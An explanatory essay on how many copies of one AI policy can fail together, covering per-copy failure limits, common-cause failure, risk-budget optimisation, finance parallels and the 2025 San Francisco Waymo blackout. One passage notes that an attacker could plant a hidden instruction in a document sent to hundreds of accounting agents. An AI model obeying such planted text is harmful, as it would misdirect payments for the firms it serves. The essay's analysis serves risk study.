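# Limiting simultaneous failures when many copies of one AI policy share the same risks

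## What a per-copy failure limit leaves out

Developers of AI systems often express safety as a probability. A company that runs delivery robots might promise that each robot has at most one chance in a thousand of stopping in the middle of a road on any given day. If the company runs a thousand robots on the same trained model, the city will also want to know how many may stop on the same day. The per-robot limit does not answer this, because it can hold both for a fleet whose robots fail one at a time and for a fleet that runs for years without trouble until every robot stops in one afternoon. Limiting simultaneous failures means bounding how many robots may stop together and how often that may happen.

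A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained model, that maps what a system observes to what it does. A *copy* is one deployed instance of a policy, and a *fleet* is all N copies of one policy in use at the same time. A fleet can consist of software, such as a thousand instances of a language model that each keep a different firm's accounts. A *scenario* is a set of conditions that a copy may meet, with a probability of occurring in a given period. A *shared scenario*, such as a city-wide power cut, reaches many copies together. A *local scenario*, such as a broken modem, reaches one copy at a time, independently of the others.

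The *window* is the period within which failures count as simultaneous. Nuclear engineers have a sensible way to choose its length. Wood, Korsah and colleagues (2015) report in *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of terminology, that international standards treat failures as coincident when the gap between them is too short for repairs. For a fleet, this suggests a window about as long as the operator needs to notice a failure and halt or patch the remaining copies.

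The *per-copy limit*, ε, is the highest failure probability allowed for a single copy in one window. It is a *chance constraint*, a requirement that the probability of a stated failure not exceed a given number. It does not directly limit the *failure count*, K, which is the number of copies that fail in the same window.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Limits of this kind fit into a research proposal called guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers can find unsafe behaviour, but when they find none, they have no rigorous figure for the risk that remains. The paper proposes deriving that figure from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. For the robots, it might be a simulator of streets, traffic and radio coverage. A *safety specification* describes which of those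 effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then supplies auditable evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Ideally the proof covers every input. Such proofs are hard to obtain even for fairly simple programs, so Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a sound upper bound on the probability that the system violates its specification. Possible errors in the world model are another reason to expect a probability rather than certainty. In their simple example, if the model errs with probability at most e at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe inside the model should stay safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.0001 and n = 100, this is about 0.99.

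A specification in this framework can cover many copies at once. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to encode the risks that a society is willing to accept, and they mention the societal risk curve, which limits how often per year adverse events of a given size may happen. A limit on the failure count would be a curve of this sort. But if an engineer writes the specification for one robot, proves a bound of 0.001, and ships the same certificate with every copy, the specification leaves out how many copies may fail at once.

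Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the best-known attempt to put the idea into practice, and it has changed course. It set out in 2024 to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work, and so to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said general-purpose models had improved so quickly that training specialised ones for the purpose no longer seemed worth much. Nora Ammann, the new director, reports in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track and moved its £18m into an open-source toolkit for modelling and verification. Ammann also judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less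 likely than before.

The toolkit's first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22m, and the programme ends in late 2027. The plan still includes probability bounds. Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, measured against what would happen if the system did nothing. Research on the ingredients also continues outside ARIA. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, argues for agents that learn world models open to formal analysis and keep refining them as they act.

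### One limit, two fleets

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 copies, and each copy's probability of failing on a given day is limited to 0.001. An optimised policy has reason to use the whole limit, so suppose each copy fails with probability exactly 0.001. Let Xᵢ be 1 if copy i fails that day and 0 otherwise, so the number of failures is K = X₁ + X₂ + … + X₁₀₀₀. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms depend on one another, so the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 per day.

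Suppose that a robot stops where it is when it loses its network connection, and that connections fail only because modems break, independently of one another. K then follows a binomial distribution. No robot stops on about 37% of days, exactly one stops on another 37%, and three or more stop on about 8%. The probability that ten or more stop on the same day is about 1 in 10 million, or roughly one such day in 25,000 years.

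Suppose instead that the modems never break, but on one day in 1,000 a power cut takes down the network across the whole city. Each robot still stops with probability 0.001 per day, so the fleet meets the same limit exactly. But K is now 0 on 999 days out of 1,000 and 1,000 on the remaining day.

| One day, N = 1,000, ε = 0.001 | Independent failures | One shared scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure count | 1 | 1 |
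| Variance of the failure count | 0.999 | 999 |
| Chance that no copy fails | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

For a single copy, the variance of Xᵢ is ε(1 − ε). If failures are independent, the variances add, so the variance of K is Nε(1 − ε), or 0.999. In the power-cut fleet, K is N times a single yes-or-no variable. Multiplying a variable by N multiplies its variance by N², so the variance of K is N²ε(1 − ε), or 999. Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes, with some failures local and others shared.

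On average, the power-cut fleet is no worse than the fleet with broken modems, and it has far more days without any failure. If every stopped robot cost the city the same amount, the two fleets would cost the same in the long run. The power-cut fleet is worse when harm grows faster than the number of stopped robots. A recovery crew that can clear ten robots a day can easily handle the broken modems, but a power cut would leave it with a thousand blocked streets, which may also hold up ambulances that people need during the cut. The power-cut fleet's record can also be badly misleading, because the fleet has about a 69% chance of getting through its first year without a failure.

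### Common-mode failure

Reliability engineers met this problem long before anyone deployed AI at scale. They had built their methods on the assumption that single components fail randomly and independently (Rubel, 1976, *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle*). Under that assumption, duplicating a critical part makes a system much safer. But sometimes one cause disabled a part and its backups together, which engineers called a common-mode failure. The Oak Ridge review *Common-mode/common cause failure* dates the problem to the first use of redundancy to improve reliability.

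For a fleet, a *common-mode failure* is the failure of several copies from one cause. Reliability engineers also call this a *common-cause failure*, but usage varies, and the technical note *On the definition of common-cause failures* found no standard definition. Some standards reserve "common-mode" for components that fail in the same manner and "common-cause" for failures that share an origin. The distinction matters little for identical copies, because a shared cause will usually make them fail in the same way.

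Wood and colleagues draw a more useful account of the mechanism from the nuclear standards. A common-cause failure needs a latent fault in several systems and an event that triggers it in all of them at about the same time. Copying a policy puts any weakness in the model into every copy, but it does not necessarily supply the trigger. Both robot fleets above have the same weakness, and only the power cut triggers it everywhere at once. Identical copies can therefore fail independently if the conditions that trigger their failures are local.

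Nuclear operators have collected data on common-cause failures for decades. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, count 2,197 events in a database to which nine countries contribute. In 173 of them, or 8%, every redundant component failed. The same happened in five of the ten events involving digital instrumentation and control. Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern is what one would expect if identical software carries identical faults. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, studied the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that design and maintenance errors were the main causes of such failures.

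### Three questions about dependence

Most of this engineering experience concerns backups, but a fleet is not a set of backups. Dependence between failures matters in at least three situations, and a result that holds in one can be misleading in another.

An engineer who stacks several protections around one system wants to know how likely they are to fail together, because any one that works prevents the harm. Dung and Mai (2025) ask this about AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten protections that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent, but with probability 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the nine extra protections add nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply failure probabilities in the same way when they suggest that a self-driving car use several kinds of sensor to detect objects,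 and they state that the failure rates must be independent.

How much it helps to check one answer with several models depends on whether their mistakes coincide. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement is no evidence that it is right. However many models take part, they produce a single answer, which is either right or wrong.

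The copies in a fleet work in different places, and each can do harm in its own way. A working robot on one street does not make up for a failed one on another, so adding copies increases the expected number of failures, whereas adding an independent backup reduces risk. Dependence between failures makes harm more likely in a system of backups, by a factor of a billion in Dung and Mai's example. In a fleet, it leaves the expected number of failures unchanged but concentrates them on fewer, worse days. If each of 1,000 robots has a 0.001 chance of failing, multiplying those chances as one would for independent backups puts the chance that all of them fail at a negligible 0.001 to the thousandth power, when the true figure may be 1 in 1,000.

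A larger fleet does not remove the problem either. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, model a fleet of AI agents that all depend on one underlying model. They measure its risk by *expected shortfall*, the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases, and prove that the shared model keeps this figure from falling below a fixed minimum, however large the fleet becomes. Their numerical parameters are illustrative, so the result describes the form of the risk but does not estimate its size for any real fleet. The robot example shows the same effect. If failures are independent, an average of 4.4 robots stop on the worst 1% of days in a fleet of 1,000, or 0.44% of the fleet. In a fleet of 100,000, the share falls to about 0.13%. If every failure comes from the power cut, the average on the worst 1% of days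 is a tenth of the fleet at either size.

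## Why optimised copies fail on the same scenarios

We assumed that the modems broke in one robot fleet and the power went out in the other. In practice, the developer has some influence over which failures remain. Preparing a robot for a rare scenario requires spending money or giving up performance, and a per-copy limit lets the developer skip some of that preparation. If shared scenarios require the biggest sacrifices of money or performance, a developer who maximises performance within the limit will skip preparing for those, and the fleet will end up close to the power-cut extreme.

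### The risk budget as a knapsack

The developer wants the best-performing policy among those that fail rarely enough:

maximise performance(π) subject to P(a copy running π fails in the window) ≤ ε

Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* that even checking one candidate against the constraint means integrating over every uncertain quantity. The general problem is also NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

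Researchers often simplify it by assuming a finite list of scenarios with known probabilities, since a finite sample can often approximate a general distribution (*Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) makes this assumption). With such a list, one can rewrite the constraint using one yes-or-no variable per scenario, as in *On the mixing set with a knapsack constraint* (2012). Let pₛ be the probability that scenario s reaches a given copy in the window. Let zₛ be 1 if the policy leaves s unhandled and 0 if it can cope, and let vₛ be what the operator saves per copy per day by not preparing for s. Suppose that at most one of the scenarios reaches a given copy on any day, that an unprepared copy always fails, and that the cost of preparing for one scenario does not depend on the others. The problem is then:

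maximise Σ vₛzₛ subject to Σ pₛzₛ ≤ ε

This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Each scenario is an item, with its saving as the value and its probability as the weight. The per-copy limit is the bag's weight limit, so it makes sense to call it a *risk budget*.

Suppose the delivery robots face four rare scenarios, with savings in cents per robot per day.

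| Scenario | Robots it reaches | Probability per day | Saving | Saving per 0.0001 of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City blackout | all | 0.0006 | 9 | 1.50 |
| Flood | all | 0.0004 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Local sensor fault | one | 0.0005 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Local blockage | one | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.40 |

With a limit of 0.001, the best choice is to leave the blackout and the flood unhandled, which reaches the limit exactly and saves 14 cents. The next best choice, leaving only the blackout unhandled, saves 9 cents.

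One can usually find a good solution by ranking the scenarios by saving per unit of probability and leaving them unhandled in that order until the next one would exceed the budget. The result may not be optimal if some of the budget is left over, but it falls short of the optimum by at most the saving from that next scenario. Here the method is exact because the top two scenarios use the whole budget.

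The developer solves the problem once and copies the answer to all 1,000 robots. Training each robot separately on the same figures would produce the same answer. So on one day in 1,000, on average, every robot stops, and on all other days none does.

The developer could have used the same budget on the two local scenarios. Each robot would still fail with probability 0.001, but independently of the others, like the robots with broken modems. That choice would save only 5 cents. Both choices meet the per-copy limit exactly, so the limit gives the developer no reason to give up the other 9 cents.

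Across the fleet, those 9 cents come to $90 a day, or $90,000 over the average of 1,000 days between fleet-wide stops. The expected number of stopped robots is the same either way. The developer's choice is therefore bad for the city if 1,000 robots stopping on one day do at least $90,000 more harm than 1,000 robots stopping on scattered days. The developer's optimisation problem does not include that difference in harm.

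A stricter per-copy limit reduces the number of failures, but in this example it removes the local ones first.

| Per-copy limit | Scenarios left unhandled | Saving | Expected failures per day | Portion due to shared scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | all four | 19 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.0015 | blackout, flood, sensor fault | 17 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.001 | blackout, flood | 14 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.0005 | flood | 5 | 0.4 | 100% |

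Halving the limit from 0.001 to 0.0005 makes fleet-wide stops rarer, but each one still involves all 1,000 robots. (A limit on the joint outcome changes the solution, as a later section shows.)

This result depends on the savings. Suppose skipping preparation instead saves 2 cents for the blackout, 3 for the flood, 5 for the sensor fault and 9 for the blockage. The best choice is now to leave the two local scenarios unhandled. This again saves 14 cents and uses the whole budget, but the failures are independent, so they no longer cluster. Optimisation concentrates failures in the scenarios that are expensive to prepare for relative to their probability, and these may or may not be shared.

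### Value-at-risk and the worst states of the market

Financial economists have studied the same effect in investors. A bank's *value-at-risk*, or VaR, is the loss it has only a stated probability, such as 1%, of exceeding over a stated period. From January 1998 regulators let large banks use VaR to set the capital they had to hold against market losses, and many firms also adopted it as an internal limit. A cap on VaR is a chance constraint because it requires that the probability of losing more than a certain amount not exceed α.

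In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out how a rational investor would behave under such a cap. The investor trades a riskless bond and several stocks continuously up to a fixed date, and wants to maximise the expected utility of wealth on that date. Wealth may end below a floor with probability at most α. There is no limit if α is 1, while an α of 0 means wealth must always end at or above the floor, which is known as portfolio insurance.

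Markets in this model are complete, meaning that the investor can buy a payment that arrives only in one particular state of the world. Each state has a price per unit of probability for such a payment. The price is low when the economy does well and high when it does badly, because that is when money is scarce. This price has the same role as saving per unit of probability in the robot example, and it leads to the same kind of solution. The investor's best plan divides the states into three groups:

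- In good states, the investor behaves much like one without a limit.
- In intermediate states, the investor buys just enough protection to finish exactly at the floor.
- In the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor buys no protection at all.

The investor leaves the most expensive states unprotected, up to a total probability of α, regardless of wealth or attitude to risk. Any two investors in this market with the same α will therefore leave the same states unprotected, even if they have no contact with each other. Because the whole market is also down in these states, they lose money at the same time.

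Losses in those states are also larger than they would be without a limit, because the investor pays for protection in the intermediate states and so has less money in all the others. The effect is modest. In Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, with a floor at 90% of starting wealth, losses in the worst states are 1% to 10% larger than without a limit. The robot example has no equivalent, because a robot in it either copes or fails. But a real policy can fail more or less badly, for instance by stopping at the kerb or in the middle of a junction, and a limit on the probability of stopping gives the developer no reason to make it stop at the kerb instead of in the junction.

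Basak and Shapiro also modelled an economy with one ordinary investor and one under a VaR limit. Stock prices in it swing less than usual when the market is up and more than usual when it is down. The swings increase as the market slides towards the unprotected states, because the limited investor might still finish above the floor and buys more stock to improve the odds. Investors with full portfolio insurance never do this, and they make the market calmer throughout. Basak and Shapiro suggested that the limited investor's behaviour could help explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998.

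They attributed the problem to a limit that counts how often losses occur but ignores their size. Their alternative caps the expected loss, the average shortfall below the floor valued at state prices. An investor under this limit still ends below the floor in the worst states, but loses less than an investor with no limit because they buy partial protection in those states. They also never hold a larger share of their wealth in stocks than an investor with no limit.

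The advantage of capping expected loss rather than VaR depends on how strict each limit is. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon, a VaR probability of 5% and an expected-loss cap of 1% of wealth, losses in the worst states are almost twice as large under the VaR limit as under the expected-loss cap. Across all the cases Basak and Shapiro computed, this ratio ranges from about 1 to 16.

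### Later replies

In *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (2002), Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg accepted the mechanism but found that it matters less often than Basak and Shapiro's paper might suggest. In the original model, the limit applies on one date, after which all the limited investors drop it together and prices jump. The three economists thought this unrealistic and built a version without the jump. When half of the investors in that version were under a VaR limit, the market was usually calmer and severe losses were less likely.

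The exceptions were the largest falls. When the limit allowed a 5% chance of a large loss, falls of more than 25% became more likely than in a market without limits, even though smaller falls became rarer. Falls of more than 30% also became more likely when the floor was very high, or when investors spent heavily, which left them less able to recover from losses. *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation* (Leippold, Trojani and Vanini, 2006) finds that VaR rules could raise or lower stock volatility, but could lead banks to take more risk when volatility was already high.

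*Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (Cuoco, He and Isaenko, 2008) raised the more fundamental objection that banks recalculate VaR as conditions change, rather than calculating it once and leaving it until the final date. With recalculation in the model, a trader with a VaR limit always took less risk than one without a limit and was less likely to suffer an extreme loss.

This objection partly applies to robots. Suppose the city issues a flood warning on one day in 500, and a flood follows one warning in five. The average probability of a flood is then 0.0004 per day, as in the example, and fits within the yearly average that a developer might certify. But on a day with a warning, the probability is 0.2. If the limit of 0.001 applies to each day given that day's forecast, an unprepared robot has to stay indoors when there is a warning. The limit would still not prevent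 failures in a blackout that comes without warning.

Daníelsson and Zigrand (2007), in *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk*, objected that Basak and Shapiro's market already works perfectly, so there is no reason to regulate it. In their own model, investors take too much risk because each ignores the harm to the whole system. VaR limits make a system-wide crisis less likely, but they also make regulated investors cut their holdings at the same time, so even assets with unrelated payoffs start to move together. In a bad enough sell-off, every potential buyer may already be at the limit, leaving no one able to buy at any price.

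Other replies concern the proposed remedy, a cap on expected loss. The cap works in Basak and Shapiro's model because the investor suffers more from each further loss. Many decision-makers do not, such as a trader who brings down a bank and loses the same job however much the bank loses. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) shows that in many standard market models, such a trader can do exactly as well with a limit on expected shortfall as without one. The trader promises an enormous payment in a state so rare that the promise barely changes the expected shortfall. Buyers pay a great deal for protection in such states, and the trader uses the proceeds to make gains in the other states. Armstrong and Brigo suggest that risk managers instead limit expected utility, using a utility function that penalises large losses more than proportionally.

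Their result holds only if losses have no upper limit. Chen, Stadje and Zhang (2020), in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization*, studied firms whose wealth cannot fall below zero and whose owners care only about what remains after paying creditors. Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall limits both make these firms less likely to go bankrupt. But both lead to the same investment strategy, and when the firm still fails, creditors get nothing.

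The case Chen and colleagues study is closer to a fleet, where at most 1,000 robots can stop. An operator who would go out of business after 300 robots stopped has no financial reason to save the other 700. A limit on the size of failures therefore has to be strict enough to rule out the outcomes the operator is indifferent to.

### When the argument applies

The argument holds only if the limit binds. If the robots would fail with probability 0.0002 even without a limit, a limit of 0.001 does not affect which scenarios the developer prepares for. The remaining failures may still be shared, as half of them are in the example when the limit is 0.002, but the limit did not determine which failures remained.

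Some banks have not used up their risk budgets in the way that Basak and Shapiro's investors do. *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2005) reviews a study by Berkowitz and O'Brien of six large US banks between 1998 and 2000. At four of the six, the average reported VaR was 1.6 to 3 times the figure implied by their actual results. One explanation is that the capital requirement did not bind. Market risk accounted for only about 2% of required capital, so banks could overstate their VaR to avoid trouble with their supervisors.

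The number of robots that fail together also depends on how widely each scenario is shared. If the operator spreads the 1,000 robots evenly over 20 cities with independent blackouts and floods, a bad day in one city stops 50 robots instead of 1,000. The expected number of failures is still one per day. At least one city has a bad day on about 2% of days, but all 20 would almost never have one together. A fault in a cloud service that all the cities use would still stop all 1,000 robots at once.

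Jorion compared banks' trading revenues from 1995 to 2003 to test whether the banks were exposed to common scenarios. Correlations were low, which suggests that the banks held different positions and would not all have had to sell the same assets at once. This is reassuring about those banks in those years, but much less so about a fleet of AI copies, because banks choose their own positions while copies of one policy hold the same position by design.

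In the financial model, states that hit everyone are also expensive to insure, because they hit everyone. No market forces this on robots, but there is reason to expect something similar, since a shared scenario often takes away the cheap forms of help. When one robot loses its connection, a remote operator can send a colleague or another robot. In a blackout no one is free to send, so every robot needs its own spare battery and enough onboard computing to get off the road. But a single measure can sometimes protect the whole fleet. Backup power for the city's radio masts, for example, might cost less per robot than a second sensor. If so, the developer would save less by ignoring the blackout and would have reason to prepare for it.

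The harm a scenario causes can also differ between copies. A flood does little harm to robots on a hill, so a policy that takes location into account may behave differently there. The more the copies' circumstances differ, the less reason there is to expect them all to leave the same scenarios unhandled.

Finally, training only approximates the best policy. The scenario approach, a standard method, draws random samples of conditions and requires the policy to cope with every one. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed failure probability. Choi and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence takes 7,992 samples, even when the designer has only one number to choose.

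Many training runs will fall short of this. In the example, a developer who trains the robots on 1,000 randomly drawn days has a 55% chance of drawing no day with a blackout. With 7,992 days, the chance falls to about 0.8%. A policy trained without any blackouts may well fail in one, even though nobody weighed the drawbacks of preparing for blackouts against the risk.

### Traded risk and inherited blind spots

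A policy can fail in a shared scenario in two ways. *Traded risk* is risk that the optimisation took into account and allowed in exchange for performance. An *inherited blind spot* is a weakness that every copy receives with the policy because something was missing or wrong in the training data, the world model or the design. In both cases, all the copies fail together when the scenario arrives. The two differ in whether the certified failure probability includes the failure and in what the developer can do about it.

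Suppose the developer's simulator contains no blackouts. The best choice within the 0.001 limit then appears to be leaving the flood and the sensor fault unhandled, which saves 8 cents and gives a simulated failure probability of 0.0009. A verifier using the same simulator would confirm that figure. But the robots are not ready for a blackout either, so their true failure probability is 0.0015. The flood and the sensor fault are traded risks, and the blackout is a blind spot. The developer can remove the traded risks by tightening the limit, but no per-copy limit will bring the true probability below 0.0006 until someone adds blackouts to the simulator.

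The two can also combine. Suppose the simulator includes blackouts but gives them a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.0006. Ignoring them now seems to save 9 cents for a sixth of the true risk, so they move even further ahead at the top of the list. The developer will leave the blackout, the flood and the sensor fault unhandled, at an apparent risk of exactly 0.001 and a true risk of 0.0015. Optimisation tends to leave scenarios with underestimated probabilities unhandled, because ignoring them seems to add less risk than it really does. Since all the copies come from one simulator, they all share the mistake.

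Banks' losses in the 2008 financial crisis look more like the result of a blind spot than of trading risk. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that VaR figures at large US banks were too cautious before and after the crisis, but that during it losses exceeded VaR far too often and in clusters. An investor who trades risk as Basak and Shapiro describe knows the probabilities and exceeds the limit exactly as often as the rules allow. These banks exceeded it less often than allowed in calm times and more often in the crisis, which suggests that their models missed how quickly conditions could change. Some of them may also have been trading risk, which would be hard to distinguish from a blind spot in such data.

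For AI systems, the case for inherited blind spots is the stronger of the two. Copies of one trained model have the same weights, so apart from deliberate randomness they respond to the same input in the same way. If one copy mistakes a flooded street for a wet one, the others will too when they see the same thing. The few failures of digital control systems in nuclear plants fit this pattern. It is uncertain how often a trigger reaches many copies in a given fleet at once.

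The case for traded risk in AI is more indirect. The financial studies examine mathematically modelled investors or banks with human managers, not trained policies. The knapsack argument shows what an ideal optimiser would do with a per-copy limit, but not how closely training comes to that ideal, or whether a particular developer trained against the limit at all.

To find out whether the robots fail in blackouts because ignoring them saves money, a developer could change the costs in the simulator and retrain. In the four-scenario example, if a cheaper battery reduces the saving from ignoring blackouts from 9 cents to below 3, the best choice is to prepare for the blackout and leave the flood and the sensor fault unhandled. If the retrained robots keep moving through a simulated blackout, they failed earlier because of that saving. If they still stop, the cause is more likely a blind spot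 or a training process that has not found the better policy. The developer can check for both by adding more blackouts to the training data.

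## Finding the conditions that reach many copies at once

A developer can add blackouts to a simulator only after someone has thought of them. An operator therefore needs a list of the events that could make a large part of the fleet fail within one window. One can draw it up in four steps:

1. Fix the window.
2. List the *triggers*, the events that can turn a weakness in the policy into a failure.
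3. Estimate how likely each trigger is in one window, and what share of the fleet it would reach before the window closes.
4. Write down each copy's *fallback*, which is what it does when it cannot carry on as normal, and note whether the fallback uses anything the copies have in common, such as remote operators or a phone network.

Estimates of reach tend to be too low when copies move around. Suppose a blackout covers a third of a city and affects about a third of the delivery robots at any moment. If each delivery has a one-in-three chance of ending in the blackout, independently of the others, about 87% of the robots will have been in the blackout after five deliveries.

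Shared resources matter because a fallback can pass every test on a single copy and still fail in a fleet. For example, remote operators can respond when one robot requests help, but they can't respond to a thousand requests at once.

### Four kinds of trigger

*Outside events* include power cuts, floods, road closures and festivals. They are the easiest conditions to list because utilities and weather services keep records of them, some are scheduled in advance, and a map gives a first estimate of their reach.

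*Shared infrastructure* means the services that copies depend on, such as a cloud platform, a mobile network or a map provider. One failed server can stop robots in 20 cities, so a city map is little help in finding which copies could fail together. The operator has to trace which copies use each service, and can check the result by switching the service off in a test environment.

*Software updates* are triggers that the operator creates. A fault in an update reaches the copies that have installed it, so the operator can choose what share of the fleet to expose by releasing the update in stages.

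By contrast, a fault that has been in every copy for months still needs something to set it off. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 cars that might drive past closed ramps into construction zones. A closed ramp is a danger only to the cars that drive up to it, so these failures would probably come a few at a time. The official response can still affect the whole fleet at once. In November California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

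*Identical or copied inputs* mainly concern language-model agents, which act on text they read. For example, a thousand agents might each keep a different firm's accounts, and a supplier might email 600 of those firms the same badly worded notice about new bank details. If one agent misreads the notice, most of the others that receive it probably will too, and hundreds of firms may pay the wrong account on the same morning. An attacker could cause a similar failure deliberately by hiding an instruction in a document and sending it to every firm. Physical distance between the agents doesn't protect them, because text can reach them all within minutes.

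Using the logs from an ordinary day, an operator can find the inputs with the widest reach by counting how many different agents read each document or web page. The operator's standing instructions belong in this count too, because every agent reads them.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

The best-documented case of a shared trigger is a power cut in San Francisco, where a substation fire blacked out nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo at first declined to tell state regulators how many of its cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed some figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The city gave its own account two weeks after that in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*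 (2026).

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | First traffic lights go dark; the cars cross them without notable trouble for some hours | Waymo |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| about 3 PM | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| about 5 PM | The cars' requests for remote confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
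| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| about 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives the most reports of stopped cars | SFMTA |

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait until someone answers. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up and some cars were left waiting at junctions.

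For a single car, waiting is a sensible rule that normally causes little delay. In a fleet it can go wrong, as a small calculation with the delivery robots shows. Suppose ten remote assistants serve all 1,000 robots and each request takes a minute, so together they can answer 600 requests an hour. On a normal day, a robot asks for help once every five hours of driving. That makes about 200 requests an hour, and at any moment about three robots are standing still while an assistant helps them.

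In a blackout, suppose each robot asks for help once in every hour of driving, five times as often as usual. If all 1,000 kept driving, they would send 1,000 requests an hour, which is more than the assistants can answer. A queue would grow until only 600 robots were still driving, because the assistants can answer the 600 requests an hour that those robots send. The other 400, more than a hundred times the usual number, would be standing at junctions for about 40 minutes each. With enough assistants to answer every request immediately, only about 16 would be standing still at any moment.

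Queues of this kind give little warning. In the example, waits stay short until requests approach 600 an hour. This may be why Waymo's cars coped for most of the afternoon, and why smaller outages had not exposed the problem. Those outages showed how a car behaves at a dark signal, but did not generate enough requests to overload the assistants.

A shared resource can also spread problems to copies that the trigger never reached. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that 70 remote operators handle requests from about 3,000 Waymo cars across the United States. A surge of requests in San Francisco could therefore delay answers to cars elsewhere, although neither Waymo nor the city mentions this happening in December.

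Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. Someone has to free such cars in the right order, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

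#### How many cars failed

Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 PM. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the company's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars. The blackout covered less than a third of the city but therefore reached at least four-fifths of the fleet, roughly as one would expect for cars that move around all day.

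In the same 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the rest by hand. Waymo cautions that some of these stops came from heavier traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour or routine hold-ups such as a crowded merge, rather than dark signals, so it does not accept the total as a measure of its effect on traffic.

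One car can stop several times, so none of these figures is the failure count K. KQED and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both reported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. K for that day could be as high as 829 if any stop of two minutes counts as a failure, but it was at most about 64 if only stops that ended in manual retrieval count. Anyone who sets a limit on K has to decide which stops count as failures.

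#### What the city saw

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned several cars. The agency considers some of its records serious undercounts because staff had more urgent work during the emergency than filing reports. The city found at least four cars that first responders had moved by hand, while Waymo knew of only two.

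Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's 911 centre handled 3,978 calls that day, compared with a daily average of 2,785. The cars were blocking streets when ambulances and fire engines needed those streets more than usual.

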